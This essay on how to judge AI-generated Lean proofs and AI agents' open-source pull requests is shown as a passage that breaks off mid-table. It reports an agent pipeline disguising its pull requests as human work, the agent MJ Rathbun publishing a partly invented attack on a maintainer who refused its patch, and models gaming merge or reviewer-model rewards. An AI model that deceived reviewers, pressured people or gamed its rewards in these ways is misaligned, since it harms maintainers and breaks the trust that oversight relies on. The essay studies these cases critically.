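The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had written with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the release consisted of more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The note did not contain the proof, and in it Alpöge admitted that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

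Within about a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified it. Andrew Sutherland, editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, was among those who ran the checks. Most of these people had no obvious stake in Claude's success, so their acceptance was independent, even though they checked the proof without reading it.

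The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but few people, if any, can yet explain why it is true. Five days after the release, a rewrite cut the proof to 112,827 lines. One early guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen statements without proving them. Three mathematicians have proposed a collaborative project to produce a readable proof.

### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

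In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out what to ask when someone says that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. His first question is whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim, which Lean can't check.

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. He gives a short Lean version that looks right but refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI system asked to settle it could disprove it in one line, and Lean would accept the disproof.

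A small slip can also make a hard statement trivially true. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there are two primes, p and p + 2, that are both larger than N. If the Lean code instead said that for every pair of twin primes there is a number N smaller than both, choosing N = 0 would prove it. Lean would accept the proof, but it would show nothing about whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

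Experts make milder versions of this mistake. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one in Flyspeck, the project that formalised the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The theorem was supposed to limit the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. The formal version lets c depend on the packing, so it is a weaker theorem, though it still gives the right limit for each packing as r grows.

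The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis also once had a potential problem. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value there, and an early version of the statement depended on that value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point. People had therefore examined the statement years before Alpöge's proof.

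Some formal statements are too long to check by reading quickly. In November 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully how the code defines the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove than it should be.

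### Other questions about the code

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, because Lean has checked nothing until somebody runs it. Running it can be difficult for an outsider. When Anthropic asked him to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

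The people who checked the Riemann proof also listed its axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Without this check, a submitter could "prove" the desired theorem by adding it as an axiom. Alpöge's proof used no unusual axioms. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

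Using Mathlib's own definitions makes the first question much easier to answer. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured about 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. Because Lean checks the proofs, a person has to read only the statements. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and somebody had to compare each with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records listed the work as reviewed by agents, not people.

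One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a dispute that was still unresolved four weeks later. The conjecture says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others noticed that the text appeared to be machine-generated.

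The objection, as Kallel and El Louadi describe it, seems weak. They say the Lean statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups have it, unless Lean itself has a fault. One of the other definitions could still have a problem, and only someone who knows both Lean and this branch of mathematics can rule that out.

Better software won't entirely remove this need for human judgement. Kallel and El Louadi adapt an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made about programs in 1988. A computer needs a formal version of an informal question before it can compare the question with a formal statement. Somebody then has to decide whether that version is faithful, which is the original problem again. AI systems can still help people find mismatches. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026)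 describes a team of agents that translated a proof from quantum computing theory into formal code, recorded suspected discrepancies with the paper, and left them for people to settle.

### Why Mathlib may decline a correct proof

Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy partly because its maintainers are selective. In 2025, the library had about 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors, but only 26 maintainers who could accept new work, according to Rothgang in *Growing mathlib*. Every contribution must compile without errors and without "sorry", a word that tells Lean to skip a missing proof. A maintainer must then approve it.

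The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks for code that is general, fits the rest of the library and is easy to maintain. Suppose a contributor proves that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for real numbers. The proof is correct, but the same identity holds for integers, polynomials and any other system where multiplication is commutative and the usual rules of algebra apply. A maintainer would want one theorem that covers them all, because otherwise contributors would have to prove the identity again for other systems.

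Naming and reuse matter for similar reasons. A theorem with an unexpected name is hard to find, so somebody may add it a second time. If a contributor defines a concept the library already has, none of the existing theorems will apply to the new version until somebody proves the two definitions equivalent.

Mathlib may also decline work because of its subject. The criteria in its guidelines include whether mathematics departments usually teach or study the material and whether it interests the maintainers. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so somebody will have to repair old proofs, and maintainers can't easily do this in a field they don't know. Contributors can publish such work as a separate project that builds on Mathlib. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that a proof is wrong, especially since Lean has normally checked it before a maintainer reads it.

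### AI contributions and the review queue

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must say which tools they used and how, understand everything the AI wrote, and vouch for all of the code. The Lean community's guidelines warn that AI-written code still fell far short of the library's standards in March 2026, and that contributors who don't want to learn Lean will take more of maintainers' effort than their work is worth. Models have improved considerably since then, so the warning may now understate the quality of the code, but a contributor who can't explain a proof would still be a problem.

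In September 2025, Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* counted about 300 waiting for review. The rest presumably included unfinished work and requests that needed changes from their authors. The Initiative aimed to answer 90 percent of review rounds within a week by September 2026. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a Lean user's post on thequantummilkman, attributes part of the growth in open requests to AI tools, but acknowledges that the evidence is mostly maintainers' reports of more spam.

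When a Mathlib pull request needs only a few final changes, a maintainer can "delegate" it, which lets the author make them and give the command to merge. A study that compared only the accounts involved might count this as a self-merge, although a maintainer had reviewed the work and agreed to take it.

Other libraries now accept formal proofs without Mathlib's human review. In Tau Ceti, which the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib support, AI systems write and review the code, and people decide what the library should cover. Lean Pool collects finished projects and had 129 at one count. Two Lean developers have proposed "merely-true", a library that would take anything submitted from an approved account if Lean accepts it.

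| Library | Who writes the code | What a contribution must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, who must disclose any use of AI | Automated checks and a maintainer's approval |
| Tau Ceti | AI systems | Automated checks and AI review under rules written by people |
| Lean Pool | People or AI systems | Automated checks and a language model's judgement |
| merely-true (proposed) | Mainly AI systems | Automated checks only |

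A developer could truthfully say that any of these libraries had accepted its model's proof, but only Mathlib's acceptance would mean that an outside person had approved the code. Tau Ceti's AI reviewers have instructions to look for wrong or empty statements, while merely-true would not check for them. Tau Ceti won't submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib contributors may adapt it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

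On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted to GitHub 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Roughly 9 percent therefore led to a published result. Because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it gave the model, readers can tell how selective the release was.

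The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. By October 8, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. The withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake in a random manuscript would more likely than not have fallen in that group anyway.

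Estimates of how much Lean has checked vary. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42 percent. Buzzard wrote in November that around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. But of 290 theorems with code, he found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorem in every case, but readers could easily get that impression from a paper that comes "with Lean code".

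Buzzard saw no reason to expect the other formalisations to fail his tests, but in mid-November many of them still hadn't gone through all the tests, which anyone with enough computing power could have run. Dozens of people volunteered their machines to check the famous Riemann proof while hundreds of lesser-known results waited, which suggests that outsiders' attention is now scarcer than the means to check.

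It is too early to tell how many of the release's results mathematicians will use, but they took up an earlier OpenAI result quickly. In May, a model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. One of them later supplied an explicit constant for the result, and another said he would recommend it for a leading journal, according to Kallel and El Louadi. The October manuscripts require far more work from readers because there are so many of them.

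### The argument that proof is a social process

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that an unreadable machine proof isn't really a proof. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read it, criticise it, simplify it and use it in other work. They expected mechanical proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, since nobody would want to read them. In their view, OpenAI's release repeats the mistake on a much larger scale and uses up attention that mathematicians need for other things.

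They first object that formal definitions can be wrong. In 1750, Euler stated that the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. This works for a cube, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians spent another century arguing over such cases before they had a precise definition of the solids Euler had in mind. A Lean proof that starts from a poor definition can be free of errors and still not prove what mathematicians intended.

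DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. Lean depends on compilers and operating systems, and its kernel is software that people wrote. In the summer of 2026, the kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also failed to detect the errors.

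Finally, they doubt that an unreadable proof is useful even if it is correct, because it shows only that the theorem is true, and mathematicians want methods they can use on other problems. On the Lean community's forum, Lean Zulip (2025) similarly quotes Terence Tao as saying that machine proofs can pass every test yet lack the insight people gain by working out a proof. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, adds that students learn mathematics by reading proofs, and that an argument in the middle of a paper may turn out to be worth more than the main theorem.

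### The case for machine checking

The objection about definitions is right, but it also applies to ordinary papers, and Lean leaves much less text for people to check. A referee of a conventional paper has to judge both the statement and every step of the argument. With a Lean proof, people can concentrate on the statement, and if it uses Mathlib's definitions, others have probably already examined most of what it depends on.

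The kernel failures are more worrying because they show that a second checker adds less than it seems to if both miss the same errors, as with two AI reviewers. But checkers can improve, and a proof can go through any number of them. Lean lets people export a proof and check it independently, as its chief architect points out (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. Those guarantees still depend on the computer running the programs correctly, but the remaining risk is small.

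Human checking is also less reliable than the 1979 argument suggests. After years of work on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the referees were reportedly only 99 percent certain of it and couldn't check all the computations. The Flyspeck project later verified the proof with proof checkers. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found errors in his own work years after publishing it. They had gone unnoticed because nobody had closely checked the technical arguments of an author they trusted. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that even a careful referee has to decide subjectively whether a proof contains enough detail.

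A recent study gives some idea of how many errors are in the literature. Tim Gehrunger and colleagues, working for the research group MathArena, had GPT-6.1 Sol look for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers posted online (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The model reported major errors in about 6 percent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5 percent of 137 papers from the next two months. Gehrunger thinks authors had probably begun to run similar checks before posting. The second figure represents only two papers, and neither figure is a full error rate because the study could find only errors that the model could demonstrate.

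DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal verification would never deliver a clean result for truly interesting theorems. That prediction has failed, as Lean has now accepted complete proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

DeMillo and Lipton's point about usefulness is the strongest of their three, but a proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and Alpöge's proof removes that condition. It also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis, which guarantees that one well-known fast test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such results were already interesting with the condition attached. This is true for someone who wants to understand the mathematics, but less so for someone who needs a guarantee.

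Formal checking can also help people understand an argument that fails. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be right and advised him to formalise it. When he did so using AI agents, he had to state a claim separately that his paper had skipped. He had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but he needed to show that its value was never a square number. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. Lean confirmed that the theorem follows if the missing claim is true, so other people can now work on that claim without reading the original sixty pages.

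DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI developers submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, send somebody to explain it, and take questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme would prove very little, but the questions could reveal a badly chosen definition or a presenter who didn't understand the work. This test wouldn't establish whether a theorem is true. Alpöge might have struggled with some questions about the Riemann proof in November even though the proof was correct.

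The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. DeMillo and Lipton accept that a Lean check gives some reason to believe a result, and Fukui agrees that a Lean check can't establish a theorem's importance or make anyone understand it. They mainly disagree over whether to call an argument a "proof" before people understand it. Anyone assessing an AI system can avoid that dispute by saying which kind of acceptance its work has received.

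### What mathematicians want from AI developers

A week before OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians published recommendations on how AI companies should release results. They had received over 600 replies after asking colleagues about an earlier case, in which OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. That may be less than a majority, and people unhappy with OpenAI may have been more likely to reply. The group also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

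If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of posting a paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For results that nobody understands yet, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model write the proof in the style of a normal paper;
- put it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes;
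- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof where possible, and otherwise state clearly what remains unchecked;
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

OpenAI's October release met some of these requests. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, included Lean code for many papers and kept a public record of withdrawals. But it posted the manuscripts in its own repository, and Buzzard had to work out for himself which Lean files covered the main theorems. A clear label on each paper would have saved him and others much of that work.

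AGMAI also calls for companies to help pay for the work of understanding their results, with more support for important and complicated ones. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide which efforts to fund. A mathematician could then conclude that a result was wrong or not worth studying without losing the company's funding.

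## How submitters can win acceptance without doing better work

An acceptance can benefit the submitter even if nobody uses the work. An AI company can advertise its model's merges, and a job applicant can list them on a CV. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the open-source maintainer Neil (2026) calls successful contributions "a kind of currency", because GitHub displays them on a contributor's profile, where recruiters look at them. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it, and submitters can raise a count of merges in several ways without improving the code.

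### Sending work to many projects

Suppose ten projects have copied the same faulty function, and a developer sends each of them a patch that doesn't fix it. If each project independently has a 20 percent chance of accepting the patch, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8^10). If one does, the developer can truthfully announce that outside maintainers have merged the patch.

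A good patch would almost certainly be accepted somewhere too, so the announcement is very little evidence of quality. The table assumes careful reviewers, who accept 80 percent of good patches and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Projects tried | Good patch accepted at least once | Bad patch accepted at least once | Effect of the announcement on the odds that the patch is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | × 4 |
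| 3 | 99% | 49% | × 2.0 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | × 1.5 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | × 1.1 |

When a submitter makes ten attempts, one announced success with careful reviewers is no better evidence of good work than approval from the lax project in the earlier example, which accepted 85 percent of bad work.

Reporting every submission solves this problem. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. A bad patch sent to ten reviewers would typically get two acceptances and eight refusals, which together divide the odds by 4,096. This arithmetic assumes that the projects decide independently. If they all looked for the same faults, they would tend to accept or refuse the patch together, and extra attempts would help the developer less.

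In *Speedrunning Open Source* (2026), the developer June Kim describes trying high-volume submission by pointing AI agents at hundreds of projects, at first without any quality checks. One session produced 22 pull requests, and a maintainer of three related projects closed three of them, one in each project, within 21 seconds. Kim eventually counted 53 merges, 63 closures and eight blocks by projects refusing further submissions.

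Repeated attempts at a single project tended to backfire. Kim's system resubmitted a fix the day after a music player's maintainer rejected it, and the project soon blocked the account. But an account's bad reputation in one project doesn't usually carry over to others, so maintainers can't do much about a submitter who approaches each project only once.

### What a merge rate leaves out

Kim's 53 merges are 46 percent of the 116 requests with an outcome, but Kim announced the essay under the title *I submitted 316 AI-generated PRs to open source* (2026). If both counts cover the same work, another 200 requests were undecided, and including them lowers the merge rate to 17 percent.

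LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests on GitHub, leaves them out and divides merges by closed requests. It argues that open ones shouldn't count because they are either still under review or forgotten. That is fair for a request from last week. A request that maintainers have ignored for a year is different, because a contributor who wanted acceptance has failed to get it. LogicStar publishes the number of requests opened as well, so readers can calculate both rates:

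| Who submitted the request | Merged, out of those closed | Merged, out of all opened |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 72% |
| Codex | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Code | 87% | 78% |
| Copilot | 77% | 62% |
| Devin | 74% | 62% |

Copilot is 3 points behind humans on one measure and 9 points behind on the other. The gaps differ because a larger share of Copilot's requests are still open. Neither rate measures outside approval, since both include requests merged by the developers who submitted them.

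Microsoft gives a full set of outcomes for Copilot's work on the .NET runtime, one of the company's own projects. Of 878 pull requests, the project had merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, and 90 were still open. Microsoft's "success rate" of 67.9 percent leaves out the open requests, and including them lowers it to 60.9 percent. The choice matters less here because readers can calculate either rate from the published counts.

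A submitter might also want to leave out requests that maintainers closed without reading. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of about 33,000 agent pull requests, found that the most common pattern among rejections was closure after little or no human attention. Excluding unread requests is reasonable if the aim is to measure code quality. But a study that excludes them from the failures should also exclude unexamined merges from the successes, and companies have little incentive to do that.

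### Choosing easy tasks and receptive projects

A contributor can also get more work merged by choosing where to send it. In July 2026, the developer behind the newsletter dparkmit spent about a week sending AI-assisted pull requests to LiteLLM, a popular AI project, and got no reviews. He then had Claude survey 18 large AI projects to find which were most likely to merge a stranger's work. One of the most receptive was Dify's collection of plugins, which merged the first pull requests from about two-thirds of new contributors.

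In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, dparkmit reports that twenty-five days later he had 19 merges across three of Dify's repositories, which ranked him 101st among 2,001 outside contributors. His LiteLLM pull requests were still open and unreviewed. His methods had improved in the meantime, and he reproduced bugs himself before submitting fixes, so the merged work may well be good. But much of the difference between no merges at LiteLLM and 19 at Dify probably comes from the choice of project. He notes that the ranking doesn't measure the size or difficulty of the changes.

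The count of merged pull requests also depends on how a contributor divides the work. When dparkmit found the same bug in four plugins, he opened a separate pull request for each, but he fixed another bug in three plugins with a single request. The same kind of repair could therefore add four merges to his total or only one.

The type of task can matter even within one project. The code-review company Greptile, in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, found that OpenClaw merged 9 percent of pull requests that added features and 35 percent of those that reorganised existing code. At those rates, an agent that sends 80 reorganisations and 20 features can expect about 30 merges, while one that sends the reverse mix can expect about 14. Greptile thinks the reorganisations did better because they required a deeper understanding of the code, but OpenClaw may also not have wanted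 many of the features. Either way, an agent could double its merge rate by changing its mix of tasks.

Some contributors seem to choose tasks mainly for the credit. Neil describes three pull requests, all written by Claude, that corrected spelling and grammar in his project's comments. They came from an account that had been almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a few weeks earlier. The corrections were right, but Neil closed the pull requests because he didn't want the project's list of contributors to become a reward for asking an AI system to fix typos.

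His decision is understandable, but it shows that gaming also makes rejections less informative. A reader of the record would see three failures by Claude, although Claude had done exactly what the task required. Neil suspects the same motive behind many AI-generated vulnerability reports, since CVE notices normally credit the finder. His project now sometimes declines to issue a notice for a minor flaw, so people who report such flaws for other reasons lose the credit too.

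A fixed task list guards against submitters picking the tasks that favour them. Someone other than the submitter chooses the projects and tasks before the agent starts, and every task counts, including those the agent never finishes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had this protection because its patches all addressed issues from an existing benchmark. A public list becomes less useful as solutions enter training data and companies tune their models to the listed projects. Evaluators can reduce this problem by drawing a fresh random sample of recent issues from projects that have agreed to take part.

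If a fixed list isn't practical, a reader can at least compare the submitter's merge rate with the same project's rate for other outsiders. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit (2026) counted about 143,000 pull requests from outsiders across the 18 projects, of which about 84,000, or 59 percent, had merged. A newcomer who matched that average in Dify's plugin collection would have a slightly lower merge rate than other newcomers there.

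### Persuasive descriptions

A maintainer who is short of time may read the description of a change more carefully than the code. According to its description, one of dparkmit's merged requests improved how a whole plugin classified errors, but it affected only two of the plugin's five model types. He hadn't meant to mislead anyone, and he posted a correction after an automated reviewer spotted the mistake, but the project had merged the request with the false sentence in it. A submitter who exaggerated on purpose could have got the same result.

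Submitters can also revise their work until a reviewer stops objecting. Kim had one model write the code and Gemini criticise it, then had the first model revise it, with tests after every round. In a separate review, Gemini approved 43 percent of the work done without this process and 91 percent of the work done with it. The revised code may have been better, since it had to keep passing the tests, but part of the gain could have come from fitting the code to Gemini's preferences. Kim had not yet checked the result with human reviewers.

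Kim later offered maintainers a free filter that automatically closes pull requests with signs of low effort, such as missing tests or a description that doesn't explain the reason for the change. The filter could save them time on careless submissions, but passing it is weak evidence that the code is good. A bad patch can have tests and a clear explanation, and Kim had already built a system to avoid many of the signs the filter checks for.

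Later re-testing is a better defence against persuasive writing, because the description can't influence a measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* used re-testing and found merged performance fixes that did not deliver the promised speed. The person who runs the tests should choose the inputs without the submitter's help, because the submitter could pick a case where the change looks best.

### Hidden AI use

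Some of Kim's submissions failed because maintainers recognised or suspected AI-written work. The maintainer of tinygrad, a machine-learning library, closed 12 of 13 pull requests and eventually wrote that he wouldn't read anything written by AI. Kim says some of the rejected patches fixed real bugs. Kim's system then began disguising its pull requests as human work.

Volunteer maintainers may reasonably check a patch less if they believe a person wrote and understood it, because they can expect that person to answer questions and repair mistakes. A merge won by hiding the AI's role can then reflect trust in a human author who doesn't exist. METR also hid the authorship of patches, so that maintainers would judge only the code, but its maintainers had agreed to review AI-written work and were paid for it.

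Going by Kim's figures, AI use seems to have been a smaller obstacle than ordinary mistakes. Kim attributes 39 percent of closures to pipeline errors, such as starting from a wrong premise or working on an outdated issue, and 13 percent to AI policies or suspicion about who was behind the account. If those figures are right, perfectly hiding the source of the work would have prevented only about one closure in eight.

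Disclosing AI use to the maintainers is a defence only if contributors are honest, and projects that refuse disclosed AI work give them a reason to lie. An AI company that wants to use merges as evidence can more easily gain trust by publishing the complete list of accounts and pull requests it used, so that maintainers can object if anyone misled them.

### Pressure on the reviewer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for tasks suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because matplotlib requires that a person who understands the change be involved.

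The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent invented some of the details, and describes the post as its attempt to bully its way into the software. The agent later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

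The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. If that is true, the agent attacked Shambaugh without any person deciding that it should. Its goal was to contribute to open-source software, a maintainer was blocking it, and its operator wasn't watching.

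The post didn't get the agent's patch merged, but Shambaugh thinks a similar attack could work on someone else. Refusing a small patch normally takes a maintainer a few minutes. If refusing might also lead to a public attack that future employers could find, merging may seem easier, especially if the patch looks harmless. The risk is probably greater for people who maintain a project alone. Axios points out that smaller projects have fewer people and resources to deal with agents' submissions.

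Projects can protect individual maintainers by announcing decisions in the project's name and having a second maintainer handle any request where the discussion turns hostile. In a formal evaluation, the organisers can withhold reviewers' names from the company whose agent they are judging. If a merge follows threats or a campaign of complaints, researchers shouldn't count it as evidence of quality.

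### Trust earned for another purpose

Past merges make maintainers more willing to listen to a contributor. In February 2026, the security company Socket reported on an AI agent that had got code merged into major open-source projects and then offered maintainers its services, with the merges serving as advertising. This can be honest, since human consultants also point to their contributions, and the code may have been good. But it gives the agent's operator a reason to collect merges quickly in well-known projects, even if other projects need the work more.

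An attacker can use a record of useful contributions to gain control of a project. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The project had one overworked maintainer. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February 2024, published a release with a backdoor that could let the attacker run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

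Many of the early decisions to accept Jia Tan's patches were probably right. The mistake was to treat good patches as evidence of good intentions. Ordinary code review would also have had trouble catching the backdoor, because the attacker hid parts of it in test files and put the instructions that activated it in the packaged release, not in the public repository.

Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that new restrictions on outsiders can reduce the number of bad submissions but wouldn't stop this kind of attack, because the malicious release came from an account the project already trusted. Since October 2026, for example, GitHub projects that cap a person's open pull requests have been able to exempt anyone with a certain number of past merges. The exemption is a reasonable way to spare regular contributors, but it also makes easy merges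 more valuable to someone who wants to submit a lot of work later. Requiring a second person to check releases, however long the first has been with the project, is a better protection against an attacker.

Another well-known case of deceptive contributions, at the University of Minnesota, is weaker evidence that reviewers can be fooled. In 2020, researchers there submitted patches to the Linux kernel under false names. The patches seemed to fix small bugs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities, and the researchers concluded in their paper that such patches could get through. After the experiment caused an outcry in 2021, the kernel's maintainers barred the university from contributing and re-examined its earlier work. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the faulty test patches. The one test patch they accepted was valid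 because the researchers had misunderstood the code and failed to plant a flaw.

The maintainers also checked 435 other commits from the university. They found that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and 25 had been wrong until somebody repaired them. There was no sign that the submitters had meant harm. Reviewers had therefore let in dozens of apparently honest mistakes, which were discovered together only because a scandal prompted people to look again. Routinely re-testing a random sample of merged work could find such mistakes without a scandal.

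### Training a model to get merges

An AI company could reward a model during training whenever a project merged one of the model's patches. Maintainers object to duplicated functions and confusing code that automated tests miss, so a model trained on their decisions might learn to write code that is easier to maintain.

But training would reinforce whatever led to merges, including the tactics above, even if no one at the company wanted that. Suppose the model can either fix a typo, with a 90 percent chance of a merge, or try to fix a serious bug, with a 40 percent chance. If every merge earns the same reward, the typo fix has more than twice the expected reward per attempt, even if users would benefit far more from the bug fix.

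If a model were trained with merges as the reward, the maintainer would in effect be grading it. In most cases, the model would please a good maintainer by writing good code. But when the maintainer couldn't easily check something, such as a claimed gain in speed or the program's behaviour on rare inputs, a model trained to win approval might put its effort into the parts a reviewer would see instead.

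Maintainers can take days to reply, so a company might train a second model to predict their decisions from past merges and use its predictions as the reward. That would be much faster, but the predictor would also learn patterns that have little to do with the code. For example, a project's history with agents predicted acceptance of performance fixes better than anything researchers measured in the fixes themselves. Developers also merge many of their own agents' pull requests, so a predictor trained on ordinary GitHub data would partly learn what satisfies the person who launched the agent.

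The defences used in evaluation would help in training too. The company can assign tasks at random, so that the model can't get more reward by choosing easy ones. It can also delay part of the reward until the patch passes new tests that the model hasn't seen, and withhold that part if the project removes the patch. But a fault may take months to appear, and the company will want to train the next model before then. To find out whether the training had improved the code or only the merge rate, the company would still need verdicts from maintainers whose decisions it had never used in training.

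## What review costs volunteers and how projects have responded

Outside maintainers spend time reviewing each patch. The company whose model wrote the patch rarely pays for that time, and often nobody does. Peters, who works on open-source strategy at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cites figures that 60 percent of maintainers are unpaid and 60 percent have considered quitting.

A useful measure of this cost is reviewer time per accepted contribution. It is the time a project's maintainers spend on all submissions, including those they refuse, divided by the number they accept. If every review takes 30 minutes and one request in ten merges, each merge costs five hours. The cost also depends on how quickly maintainers can recognise work they don't want:

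| Requests merged | Time on each accepted request | Time on each refused request | Reviewer time per merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 9 hours 30 minutes |

Maintainers can reject obviously bad patches fairly quickly. Patches that look right but aren't take far longer to review, so a model that makes subtler mistakes could add to maintainers' work even if it also writes more good code. Maintainers can save time by refusing anything they still doubt after five minutes, but they will then turn down some good work, and their refusals become weaker evidence that a patch is bad.

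In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, who directs the company's open-source programs, explains why the work of reviewing contributions has become a problem. Contributing used to take real effort, which filtered out people with little interest in the project. AI has made pull requests much easier to create but not to review.

### What maintainers told the Linux Foundation

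The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that supports many open-source projects, published a survey on AI's effects in October 2026. Red Hat, which sells software built on open source, sponsored it. Maintainers reported more contributions and a lot of slop, especially in large projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*:

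| | All projects | Large projects |
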